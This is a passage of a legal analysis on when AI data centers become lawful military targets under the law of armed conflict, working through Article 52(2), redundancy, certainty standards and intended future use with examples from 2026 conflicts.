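# Frontier AI data centers as lawful military objectives under the law of armed conflict

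## What an AI data center is and which law governs an attack on it

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the body of international rules on how parties may fight a war. Its central rule on targets allows attacks on military objectives and prohibits attacks on civilian objects. An AI data center, a site full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models, can be either. It can process intelligence for an army, answer schoolchildren's homework questions, or do both. The treaty rules on targeting do not mention data centers; they were written for factories, bridges and barracks. Since Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, lawyers have had to apply these rules to real cases.

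### The physical site

The buildings contain rows of server racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Engineers pack the chips tightly so they can exchange data quickly, and connect the racks with network cables and switches so thousands of chips can work on one task. Fans cannot remove all the heat this produces, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air. Electricity comes from the public grid, gas turbines on or near the site, or both, with diesel generators in reserve.

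The largest of these sites use as much power as a city. Epoch AI's latest estimate puts Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, at 1,246 megawatts for the computing hardware alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates for individual sites to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

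A site of this size is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts recognize one on satellite images by its cooling units, its row of backup generators and its electrical substation. The analysts often cannot find out who uses the chips, or how much of a site each company rents, because the companies keep many of those contracts secret. The legal status of a data center depends mostly on its use, so an attacker with excellent images may know a building's position and power supply but not know enough about its use to judge whether an attack would be lawful.

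The computers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces an AI model by processing large amounts of data over weeks or months and adjusting the model weights, the stored numbers that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model each time a user sends it a request. An officer who has a language model summarize intercepted messages relies on inference, and the training of that model may have ended a year earlier on another continent.

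An observer cannot tell from the hardware which kind of work a site does. Most of the chips in Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic across three American states, were doing inference when Albergotti (2025) reported on it in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*. An operator can presumably shift chips from one kind of work to the other without any change visible in satellite images.

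A site also does not need to be near its users. Epoch calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a language model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words. A server hall far from the front can therefore serve a planning staff. Delay matters more for weapons. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, treats it as the main obstacle to using AI in highly time-sensitive operations, which is why armed forces often move computing close to the place of use or into the AI-enabled system itself.

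### Three model facilities

Real sites mix owners, users and kinds of work, so it helps to apply the rules to three simplified ones.

The base hall is a server hall on a military base that serves the armed forces. American rules on cloud contracts make this a natural arrangement for forces abroad. As Just Security explains, contractors must store the Defense Department's data inside the United States unless the servers are on the Department's premises or the appropriate official authorizes another location.

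A shared cloud site is a commercial building in which military and civilian customers rent computing from the same company. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, which does not identify the buildings used for military work. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), suggests that this model will spread because only commercial providers can currently manage computing at the scale modern military operations need.

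The training campus is a hypothetical large site that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time, and has no military customer. It isolates the case in which a site's only connection to a war is what its models might do later. Its layout can be pictured as similar to the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 18 operational buildings. Amazon owns the chips there and Anthropic uses them. The comparison is limited to layout because outsiders cannot confirm that any real campus has no military customer. A campus that trains models for one company may also run them for that company's clients, including military ones, and Just Security cites reports that American forces used an Anthropic product during the 2026 operation against Iran.

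### Two bodies of law

Two separate bodies of international law apply when one state attacks a data center in another. The law on the use of force governs whether a state may use force against another. It is found chiefly in the Charter of the United Nations, which prohibits force between states in Article 2(4) and preserves the right of self-defense in Article 51. The law of armed conflict governs how the parties fight, and it binds aggressor and victim equally. Just Security therefore leaves aside whether Iran had any right to strike the Gulf states, since the answer would not change the status of the buildings it hit.

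The same attack can be lawful under one body of law and unlawful under the other. A state that starts an illegal war and destroys the enemy's base hall has violated the Charter, but its choice of target may have been lawful. The victim of that war has the right to fight back, but it violates the law of armed conflict if it bombs a purely civilian data center. The two bodies of law are kept separate because nearly every government at war believes or claims that its cause is just. If the protection of civilians depended on that claim, neither side would owe civilians any protection.

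An armed conflict between states begins when one state engages in hostilities with another. Just Security cites the *Tadić* decision of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* for this rule. No declaration of war is necessary, and the prevailing view is that a single strike can be enough. On February 28, 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked it, Iran launched drones and missiles at neighboring states, and some of the targets in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were not American military facilities. In Just Security's view, this bombardment began an armed conflict between Iran and each of the two states, so the law of armed conflict already applied when the drones reached the data centers.

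A government that bombs a rival's training campus in peacetime is therefore still bound by the targeting rules, because the bombing itself starts an armed conflict. The government must answer under both bodies of law. Espionage, sanctions and export controls, however hostile, do not start an armed conflict.

### Article 52(2) and the states it binds

Most of the argument depends on the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I, which entered into force in December 1978. The article limits attacks "strictly to military objectives". An object qualifies only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and if its "total or partial destruction, capture or neutralization", "in the circumstances ruling at the time ...".

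An object has to satisfy both halves of the definition, and Cyber Law Toolkit's *Military objectives*, an online reference on international law and cyber operations, adds that the assessment proceeds case by case. AI data centers therefore have no status as a class. Each building has its own status, which can change with the circumstances. In this definition, "purpose" means an object's intended future use, as distinct from its present use. The definition also covers an advantage gained through "neutralization", such as by cutting off a data hall's electricity, which stops the computation but may leave every chip intact.

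Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports that 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. Russia, Ukraine, China, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain are parties, so the treaty applies directly between Russia and Ukraine. It does not bind Iran in its conflict with the Emirates, even though the Emirates joined, and it does not bind the United States or Israel in their conflict with Iran.

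Customary law covers those conflicts. A customary rule exists when states follow a practice and accept it as law, and it then binds even states that never joined a treaty on the subject, except any that persistently objected while the rule was forming. The evidence that Article 52(2) has this status is strong. Some states outside the Protocol accept its definition as custom, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regards it as custom in both interstate and civil wars. Just Security goes further and calls the definition universally accepted, citing the American *Law of War Manual* among other authorities. So a lawyer in Washington, Tehran or Jerusalem starts from the same definition as one in Kyiv. They may interpret it differently, however, and the disputes over data centers are mostly about interpretation.

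### The order of questions

A lawyer advising the attacker can work through six questions. If the answer to either of the first two is no, other rules apply instead of this definition. If the answer to the third is no, the site is a civilian object and the analysis ends.

1. Is there an armed conflict? If there is none, and the planned operation would not start one, the Charter and the ordinary law of peacetime govern alone. The lawyer also has to check where the site stands, since a data center in a neutral state, one that is not a party to the conflict, brings in further rules.

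2. Is the target an object? Buildings, racks, cables, chillers and substations clearly are. The technicians inside are persons, and other rules determine when an attacker may target a person. Model weights are data, and states disagree on whether data can be an object at all, just as they disagree on whether a cyber operation that only manipulates data amounts to an "attack". The lawyer must also decide *which* object is in question. Epoch AI, for its statistics, counts buildings up to roughly ten kilometers apart as one data center. A targeting lawyer cannot do that, because military work in one building does not by itself turn a separate building across the road into a military objective.

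3. Is the object a military objective? This is the test of Article 52(2), and the answer is binary: every object that is not a military objective is civilian. "Dual-use object", a common name for something that serves both soldiers and civilians, is not a third category. If doubt remains about an object that normally serves civilians, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not in military use. The base hall will usually meet the test with little argument. The shared cloud site requires knowledge of what its customers do there, and the training campus raises the question whether possible future use can ever be enough.

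4. Does the object enjoy special protection? Some objects have extra rules of their own because, as ICRC (2017) explains, they are especially important to the victims of war or to civilians, or especially vulnerable. Hospitals are the familiar case. Dams and nuclear power stations have a rule that can protect them even when they *are* military objectives, and for that reason the lawyer has to ask this question after a "yes" to the third. The Protocol contains no such rule for data centers. A data center might benefit indirectly, though. In a position from 2019, which the Cyber Law Toolkit reproduces, France extends the special protection of hospitals to the digital services and data that they need in order to operate, and a shared cloud site may well host some of those.

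5. Is the expected civilian harm excessive? This is the rule of proportionality. The attacker compares the deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects that it expects with the concrete and direct military advantage that it anticipates, and must refrain if the harm would be excessive. The comparison is separate from the third question. Australia and Canada both made the point when they ratified the Protocol, in declarations that the Dutch Treaty Database records: in their understanding, the command to attack only military objectives does not deal with incidental damage. A shared cloud site does not become a civilian object because many civilians depend on it. Their dependence counts here, to the extent that its loss would lead to one of the listed harms.

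6. Has the attacker taken precautions? Under Article 57 of the Protocol, and under custom, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective. Lawyers tend to put precautions last, but verification has to come early, because without it nobody can answer the third question.

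The answers do not have to be right in hindsight. Under Australia's 1991 declaration, commanders decide based on their assessment of the information available to them at the time, and Canada's 1990 declaration rules out judging them on facts that came to light afterwards. This allowance could matter a good deal for data centers, because the decisive facts are in confidential contracts between cloud companies and their customers. But a commander who has made no serious attempt to learn who uses a building has not done everything feasible to verify the target, and the presumption that a normally civilian building is in civilian use still applies when the contracts are secret.

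## The test for a data center that armed forces are using

Even when an army is using a data center, an attacker must establish both requirements of Article 52(2), effective contribution and definite military advantage. The first is fairly easy to establish once the attacker knows what the computers are doing. Lawyers disagree more about the second, largely because cloud companies build their systems to survive the loss of a building.

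### Nature, location and use

An object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Purpose matters mainly for sites that armed forces do not yet use, which leaves the other three for a data center they already use.

An object is military by nature if its character is military. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, part of a Canadian military handbook, gives weapons, equipment, vehicles and bases as examples. France's 2019 position, reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit, adds the workstations of the armed forces and their command and surveillance networks. Commercial AI hardware fits this category badly because the same model of chip can be used to rank targets or to write advertising copy.

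In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, divide a data center into three parts: the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. They think the building, cooling equipment and backup power are unlikely to be military by nature unless they form an integral part of military infrastructure. Location counts when the place itself has military significance, so they think a data center building will rarely qualify on that basis unless it stands somewhere like a military base.

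"Use" refers to an object's current function, and civilian-owned objects can qualify. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* includes schools, factories and telecommunications systems among the objects that can become lawful targets through military use, even if temporary, when they meet both parts of the definition.

The base hall contributes by its nature as part of the base's infrastructure, by its location on the base, and by its use in running the armed forces' software. In their Just Security analysis, the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt describe a data center that stores only the personnel records of civilian employees with no connection to military capability, such as park rangers working for the US Army Corps of Engineers, and conclude that it makes no effective contribution. If a base hall held only such records, the attacker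 would have to rely on nature and location alone, and would then have to explain what military advantage it gained by destroying them.

The shared cloud site has no military nature or location, so its status depends on what runs there. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the contribution to military action self-evident if a site processes military intelligence, supports operational planning or powers military AI. They call the threshold relatively low, but the authorities they cite disagree on how low. Under the American *Law of War Manual*, the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate". A study group of the International Law Association required "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". A targeting model meets both standards. Software that schedules truck maintenance for a brigade easily meets the American standard but may not meet the study group's.

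The military share of a data center's work can be small. France gives the military use of *part* of a network as its example of use. In a 2023 position on cyber operations, also reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit, Costa Rica wants the attacker to assess each computer, cable or router that it can separate from the rest. Under that approach, an army's rack could be a military objective while the racks beside it remain civilian. A cyber operation might be able to affect only the army's rack, but a large bomb would damage the others too.

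### What armed forces run on commercial computers

Public records show that militaries rely heavily on commercial AI, but they seldom connect a military task to a particular building. The exceptions are mostly dedicated facilities. Cloud companies group their data centers into regions, and The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two regions for the Pentagon, with data centers in Des Moines, Iowa, and in Northern Virginia. Oracle operates Pentagon-specific facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon has similar regions but does not publish their locations. Legally, these sites are close to the base hall, even though private companies run them. Google's arrangement is harder to classify because the Pentagon uses both Google's ordinary public cloud and separate networks that are not connected to the internet, depending on how sensitive the data is.

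Anthropic's Claude is the frontier model whose use in combat operations has drawn the most attention. It reached classified networks largely through Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, and American forces used it in the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Intercept cites reports that Claude accelerated the airstrikes on Iran. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) relies on a *Washington Post* report that AI-enabled systems helped American forces identify, locate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

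None of this establishes which buildings did the computing. Klonowska and Schmitt presume that Amazon data centers were involved, because Amazon is the primary cloud provider for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That is a reasonable inference about the company, but it would not help a commander choose between two Amazon buildings.

The Pentagon has since changed suppliers. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply chain risk. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an official who said that some of the companies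 had active contracts and others had only agreements so far.

By September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. He told reporters that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now use versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

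The change of supplier means that old targeting intelligence can be wrong. A hall that ran Claude for Maven in March may have had no military work left in September. If so, an attacker who relied on the March information in September would be bombing a civilian object.

Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries Reuters reporting, says that soldiers use these systems for planning, logistics and targeting, and that more than 1.3 million defense personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, in its first five months. The number of users is a poor guide to how much the platform contributes militarily. One official told Vincent that users of GenAI.mil could not build AI agents or connect the platform to their email, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

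In October 2026 the software company Air won a contract worth up to $200 million over five years to supply readiness software for Next Generation Command and Control, an Army program (Edwards, 2026, *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2*). The same month the Pentagon began a pilot in which AI will help manage the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The Army software would probably count more toward making a data center a military objective, because supporting the readiness of combat units has a clear connection to military action, whereas sorting documents by secrecy level is closer to office administration. Under the International Law Association's formula, the case for treating a building that did only the sorting as a military objective would be weak.

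Israel is one of the few cases outside the United States where reports link a military task to a location, though they identify only the host country, not the data center. Unit 8200 of the Israeli army reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls and ran an OpenAI language model on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025, according to Just Security.

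### Why a contract with the company is not enough

In Klonowska and Schmitt's view, Amazon's relationship with an army does not make an Amazon building a target. They say the building that the attacker strikes must itself be in military service or be certain to enter it. This is harder for an attacker to establish than the existence of a military contract, since news reports often reveal contracts but not server logs.

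The definition supports them, because it classifies objects, not companies. If Amazon's place in the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract were enough to make its data centers potential targets, every one of them would have become a potential target when the contract was signed, including those that serve only shops and schools. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, similarly told The Intercept that legality depends on whether the specific facility is serving military operations at that moment.

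Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a center used "solely or primarily" for military applications is targetable, and that one supporting the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability falls in that category. This makes sense for the reserved regions in Iowa and Virginia, but it would be a mistake to extend it to every building that belongs to one of the four contractors. Alcala and Nasu give contracts real weight as evidence of what an army intends to do with a facility later.

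Past military value is not enough either. Klonowska and Schmitt say that an attacker may not strike a data center merely because it trained a language model that armed forces later used. Bombing the data center would not affect a finished model that now runs elsewhere. The Intercept asked Kalpouzos a version of this question about the Amazon site in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude. He answered that it depends on the facts at the time of the strike. If the site were currently fine-tuning a model in operational use, for example to improve how it classifies objects, that work could make the site targetable.

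### What makes a military advantage definite

Klonowska and Schmitt consider the second half of the definition more significant in an ongoing conflict. They quote two explanations of the word "definite". In its commentary on Additional Protocol I, the ICRC rules out an attack that "only offers potential or indeterminate advantages" and adds that those who order or carry out an attack must have enough information to take this requirement into account. Under the American *Manual*, the advantage must be "concrete and perceptible" rather than hypothetical or speculative, but it need not be immediate.

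Both explanations concern how clearly the attacker can identify the gain, and neither sets a minimum size for it. For example, a commander who cuts the power to a hall that runs the enemy's targeting model on the eve of an offensive can say what the enemy will lose and when, unlike one who bombs a commercial data center because it might hold something useful.

The data hall on the base can fail this part of the test. If the army has moved its work elsewhere and left the servers disconnected, the hall is still military in nature and still on a base, but destroying it would not hinder the army unless the army could put it back into service.

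### Redundancy

Cloud companies keep copies of data in several data centers so that a fire or a hack at one of them does not destroy the data or interrupt the service. If an army stores the same satellite images at four commercial sites and its enemy destroys one, the army can still open every image.

Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the destroyed site was still a military objective because the strike offered a definite, though limited, advantage. In their view, the attacker must weigh that limited advantage against civilian harm. Alcala and Nasu are less sure that the advantage is sufficient, and write that the loss of a single server might not provide the advantage the definition requires if the same information is stored in multiple locations. They add that specialized computers may not qualify when several alternatives exist, even if those computers are valuable to the enemy.

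Whether the advantage shrinks or vanishes matters most where a strike would harm almost no civilians. Suppose an unstaffed hall in the desert holds one of the four copies and serves no civilian customers. If the advantage only shrinks, the attacker may lawfully destroy the hall, because even a small advantage outweighs negligible harm. If the advantage vanishes, the hall may be a civilian object, in which case the attack is unlawful however little harm it does. At a busy shared cloud site, the answer will often be the same either way, because a very small advantage cannot justify much civilian harm.

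The disagreement is over whether going from four copies to three is itself an advantage for the attacker. The army has one fewer backup and may have to take time to make another, and the next strike will do more damage. But no operation has been hindered yet and the next strike may never come, so the gain looks like the speculative kind that the ICRC and the Pentagon both exclude. For an isolated strike on a perfect copy, Alcala and Nasu seem to have the better argument.

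Klonowska and Schmitt's view is stronger when the attacker can reach the other three sites and has a real plan to do so. Germany's 2021 position on cyber operations, which the Cyber Law Toolkit reproduces, offers some support. When a cyber attack is part of a combined attack on one installation, Germany measures advantage and civilian harm against the attack as a whole. The analogy is loose, because four sites are not one installation and Germany was discussing proportionality. Still, an attacker can cite the loss of the images as its advantage only if it can destroy all four copies.

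Unlike stored data, spare computing capacity can be used up. Suppose four equal sites share the work of running a military model, each at 70 percent of capacity. Together they do 2.8 sites' worth of work, so if one is lost, the other three can do all of it at about 93 percent of capacity, and the army loses only reserve capacity. If each had been running at 90 percent, the four would have been doing 3.6 sites' worth of work, and the remaining three would leave one-sixth of it undone.

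Even then, the operator of a shared cloud could serve the army first and drop civilian customers, so the army would lose little service and civilians would lose a great deal. To predict the military advantage, the attacker would need to know the load on the system and which customers the operator would serve first, and it is unlikely to know either.

That difficulty does not arise when only one hall can run a targeting model, perhaps because no other site has both enough chips and the security approvals for the data. Klonowska and Schmitt expect a considerable advantage from damage to a center that provides highly advanced processing for military AI, and Alcala and Nasu's objection does not apply, because the army has no alternative. Human analysts could go on choosing targets, but more slowly, and the attacker can identify that loss of speed as an advantage. A replacement could take a while.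 According to Republic World, newer AI suppliers told Reuters that the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret networks in under three months, down from 18 months or longer, but a war can end sooner than that.

The Pentagon's new purchasing policy also affects this calculation. Michael called it a mistake to have depended on a single model, Vincent reported, and the department now wants several. Michael's reasons were commercial and technical, but an army that can switch models also loses less when an enemy disables one. This holds only if the models run in different places. TechSpot notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the models' computing environments, and destroying a hall that housed two rival models would disable both.

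### How certain the attacker must be

The law does not set a percentage of certainty that an attacker must reach. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose a framework for thinking about uncertainty, in place of the single fixed threshold of "certain enough" that they say people tend to imagine. Drawing on that work, Klonowska and Schmitt list four factors that matter: the value of the effect the attacker wants, the chance of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty, and the harm to civilians if the identification is wrong. A commander would therefore need better evidence to attack a shared cloud site that may run hospital systems than to attack a remote hall with few customers. An attack made without sufficient certainty is unlawful as an indiscriminate attack, a rule Klonowska and Schmitt take from the appeals judgment in *Galić*, a case before the same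 tribunal as *Tadić*.

This flexible standard is weak because it lets commanders justify attacking a target despite more doubt the more they value it, and an enemy's AI systems are likely to rank high on any target list. The presumption of civilian status works against that tendency.

The United States, which Article 52(3) does not bind, added a presumption to its *Manual* only in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that an object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates that it is a military objective, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*. The Pentagon's announcement, republished as Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, also describes a new subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*,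 Voss (2023) considers the changes significant but confusing to implement. The word "indicates" is difficult to apply to data centers because a leaked invoice for military computing, for example, is some evidence of military use but may not identify the building.

France and Germany put the rule in slightly different ways in positions that the Cyber Law Toolkit collects. France applies the presumption directly and expressly rejects the approach of the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, under which a commander in doubt may decide after a careful assessment. Germany requires the careful assessment and then applies the presumption if substantive doubts remain. If months of intelligence work left the use of a cloud site unclear, France and Germany would forbid the attack, while a commander following the *Tallinn* approach, as France describes it, might still conclude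 that the site is a target.

Such cases will be common. Buzatu explains that cloud systems spread work across many machines and can send it to different places according to demand. Outsiders cannot follow the data or tell which program is running at a given site at a given moment, and operators prefer this for security and business reasons. Sometimes the operator does not know either. The Intercept reported that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud services.

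Buzatu warns against ignoring military work whenever civilians use the same site, because that overlooks a real contribution to the enemy's operations. Buzatu also warns against treating any site with some military function as military, because that would make the presumption of civilian status meaningless. An attacker also cannot bomb a data center to find out what it does, although Iranian state television gave roughly that reason for the strikes on Amazon's sites.

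An attacker may, however, know more than the public does. An intelligence service that has broken into an operator's network may know exactly which racks serve an army, and its government may never publish the evidence. Outside lawyers would then be unable to tell a well-founded attack from one based on a guess. The evidence also goes out of date quickly, because an operator can move a military program to another city in the time it takes to plan an airstrike.

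## Data centers with no present military use

The computers on the training campus do no work for the enemy's armed forces, so an attacker cannot justify a strike by the campus's present use. The attacker could still argue that the armed forces intend to use the campus, that they depend on the models trained there, or that the campus helps the enemy stay in the war by earning money and adding to national power.

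### Intended future use

An empty hotel can be a military objective the day before the enemy's general staff moves in, because purpose covers intended future use. In *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security, July 2026), Michael Schmitt explains that a commander who is highly confident that the enemy will use an object should not have to wait until it does. He also considers the criterion easy to abuse, because commanders must infer future use rather than observe it. If the mere possibility of military use were enough, he writes, the number of targets would be astronomical.

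Waiting for visible proof of military use is riskier with a data center than with a hotel, because the commander may never get any. An army that moves into a hotel brings trucks and radios that a drone can film, but it may need only an account, a secure connection and some software to start using a server hall, which looks the same afterwards.

Alcala and Nasu read "purpose" broadly. Their Lieber Institute post draws on their longer article in the *Military Law and Law of War Review* on the criterion's history and state practice. They conclude that states have long regarded some seemingly civilian infrastructure, including oil refineries, as military objectives because of its intended design or latent military potential. They call such objects "dual-purpose". A dual-use satellite already does both military and civilian work, whereas a dual-purpose satellite may do only civilian work, such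 as removing debris from orbit, but be able to damage other spacecraft.

In their view, a data center can qualify in the same way before any army uses it. Ownership of the computing equipment, or a contract that provides for its military use, can be enough to show the enemy's intent. They add that servers could also qualify if they have specific capabilities that would serve a military interest. Their examples are servers that can set up secure connections for analyzing operational data, and specialized computers powerful enough to be an alternative source of computing for real-time battlefield simulations. The second example comes close to describing a frontier training campus.

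They also cite El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that supports American nuclear weapons simulations. It is a poor example of capability alone, because an attacker could point to its present use in a weapons program. The example does not show that a commercial machine of the same speed would be a military objective because of its speed.

Alcala and Nasu reject any presumption that data centers are targetable and require a good-faith assessment of both halves of the definition. The enemy's alternatives also count, so a country with a single frontier campus would be more exposed than a country with twenty, whose army could turn to the others if it lost one.

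Klonowska and Schmitt apply a stricter test in their Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes, concluding that the attacks were unlawful if the buildings were not in military use and "would not almost certainly be so used in the future". Schmitt's test in his July article is slightly less demanding. He requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will in fact use the object, and he excludes worst-case assumptions and "mere capacity for conversion to military use". That last exclusion contradicts the idea that powerful hardware can be enough to make a data center a military objective.

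Schmitt's example is two warehouses owned by Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. Ukrainian drones struck them in July 2026 and killed eight employees. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. In Schmitt's view, if the warehouses held only ordinary electronics that could go into drones, and nobody had bought those electronics for the military or committed them to military production, both the electronics and the buildings were civilian. The chips on the training campus are in the same position, because an army could use them but has not bought or reserved them.

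The two readings partly agree about contracts. Klonowska and Schmitt dismiss the general relationship between Amazon and an army, while Alcala and Nasu refer to a contract for the military use of particular equipment. Suppose an attacker obtains an order that assigns one hall of the campus to the air force from November 1, and learns that technicians are already connecting the hall to a military network. All four lawyers would probably accept this as evidence of purpose. A framework agreement that lets the air force rent computing capacity anywhere in the company's cloud would not satisfy Klonowska and Schmitt, because it does not identify a building. Alcala and Nasu might give it some weight, though they do not explain how specific a contract must be.

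A contract clause that allows the government to take over the campus in wartime is harder to judge. It shows that the government has considered a takeover, which supports the broad reading. But many governments can requisition private property in wartime without a contract, so the clause does not show that this government will take this campus. On the strict reading, the attacker would still need evidence of a decision to use the clause, such as an order to the operator or the transfer of military software.

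State practice gives the broad reading some support, but mostly for other kinds of objects. In their post, Alcala and Nasu mention oil refineries, which make fuel that armies use in large quantities, and "other enemy infrastructure". They name no state that claims a right to bomb civilian computers merely because an army could use them. The explanations that governments gave in 2026 fit the strict reading better because they were claims about current use. Zelensky said that the warehouses were already supplying the drone industry, and Iranian state television spoke of the Amazon sites' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The American *Manual* gives some support to each reading, since it sets a low threshold for the contribution but excludes speculative advantages.

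Treating hardware as evidence of intent also creates a problem. Schmitt rejects the suggestion in a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare that oil installations are military objectives by nature. He argues that an object that qualifies by nature does so permanently, while use and purpose can lapse. A computer's power doesn't depend on whether an army wants it, so if capability were enough to establish purpose, a campus could remain a target throughout a war in which the army never showed any interest in it. The broad reading is persuasive as long as capability only supports other evidence, such as evidence that the army has lost its own data centers and is looking for this kind of replacement. Without such evidence, the strict reading fits the words "intended future use" better, because a machine's capability doesn't show how anyone intends to use it.

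### Models trained for military use

A campus with no military users may still have trained the model that an army uses. In Klonowska and Schmitt's view, attacking the campus offers no definite military advantage if the training is over. Similarly, bombing a factory that made artillery shells last year but now makes tractors would not reduce the enemy's stock of shells. The earlier training may suggest that the company will also train the army's next model, but that is an argument about the campus's purpose, meaning its intended future use, and the attacker has to support it with evidence of that intention.

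The law gives neither training nor inference a status of its own. Klonowska and Schmitt list training, updating and running military AI together as work that can make a data center a military objective. In practice, the two differ in timing, because an army loses a model at once if an attacker destroys the only hall that runs it, whereas the loss of a hall that is training a model deprives the army of something it does not have yet. A delayed advantage can still count, but the attacker has to be able to say what capability the army will lose.

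If the defense ministry orders a model that plans drone attacks and the campus begins a three-month training run, the campus has a military customer and no longer counts as a data center with no present military use. The run resembles weapons production, and Schmitt includes the materiel that enables the enemy's forces in "military action". The halls doing the training therefore contribute to military action by their present use, weeks before any soldier uses the finished model.

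The attacker has to find out which halls those are. Schmitt compares this with a fuel depot where only the tanks that hold military fuel are potential military objectives and the others remain civilian. If the run occupies one of the campus's 18 buildings, the other 17 keep their protection. A very large run could use all 18 at once, and each would then be contributing.

How much a strike would set the army back depends on whether training can resume elsewhere. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. If they keep a recent copy at another campus with enough free chips, a strike in the tenth week may delay the model by a few days. If no other campus is available, the model may arrive months late or never. An attacker that expects to finish the war before the model would have been ready will struggle to identify any military advantage from the strike.

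When the run ends, the campus becomes civilian again, unless the attacker has a reasonable basis for expecting more military work there. After Israel destroyed the al-Jalaa tower in Gaza in 2021, commentators disagreed about how strong that basis must be. One critic, Haque, argued that the tower was not a military objective by purpose, partly because Israeli forces would presumably keep it under surveillance. *The IDF Attack on al Jalaa Tower*, published in Just Security, replied that Israel could surely destroy a purely military facility that Hamas had abandoned, in case Hamas returned for its equipment or started using it again.

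Neither argument transfers easily to the campus. Surveillance that can detect people returning to a tower cannot detect a ministry starting another training run over a network connection. But the abandoned facility in the example had been purely military, whereas the campus returned to ordinary commercial work when the ministry's run ended, so one finished order is weak evidence that another will follow. A contract for a new version every year would be much stronger evidence.

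**Retraining a deployed model.** An army may run a targeting model on its own base and use the campus to update it. If the enemy starts using a new kind of vehicle camouflage, for example, technicians can retrain the model with images of it and send the army the improved version. This is present military use, as Kalpouzos's answer about fine-tuning and Klonowska and Schmitt's inclusion of updating both suggest.

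The contribution is easy to show, but the military advantage of an attack may be small. Updating a model usually takes far less computing than training it from scratch. Suppose the weekly update needs 2,000 of the 500,000 chips on a campus, or 0.4 percent. If the army can rent 2,000 similar chips at many other sites, destroying the campus might delay one update by a few days, and Alcala and Nasu's point about alternatives would apply. The attacker has a better case if only this campus holds the battlefield data or the security approvals, or if the update must arrive before an offensive.

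**A general model the armed forces will probably adopt.** In the most realistic variant for a frontier developer, the company trains one model for everybody, including programmers, students and shops, and expects the armed forces to buy it too. No military work is under way, so the attacker again has to rely on the purpose criterion.

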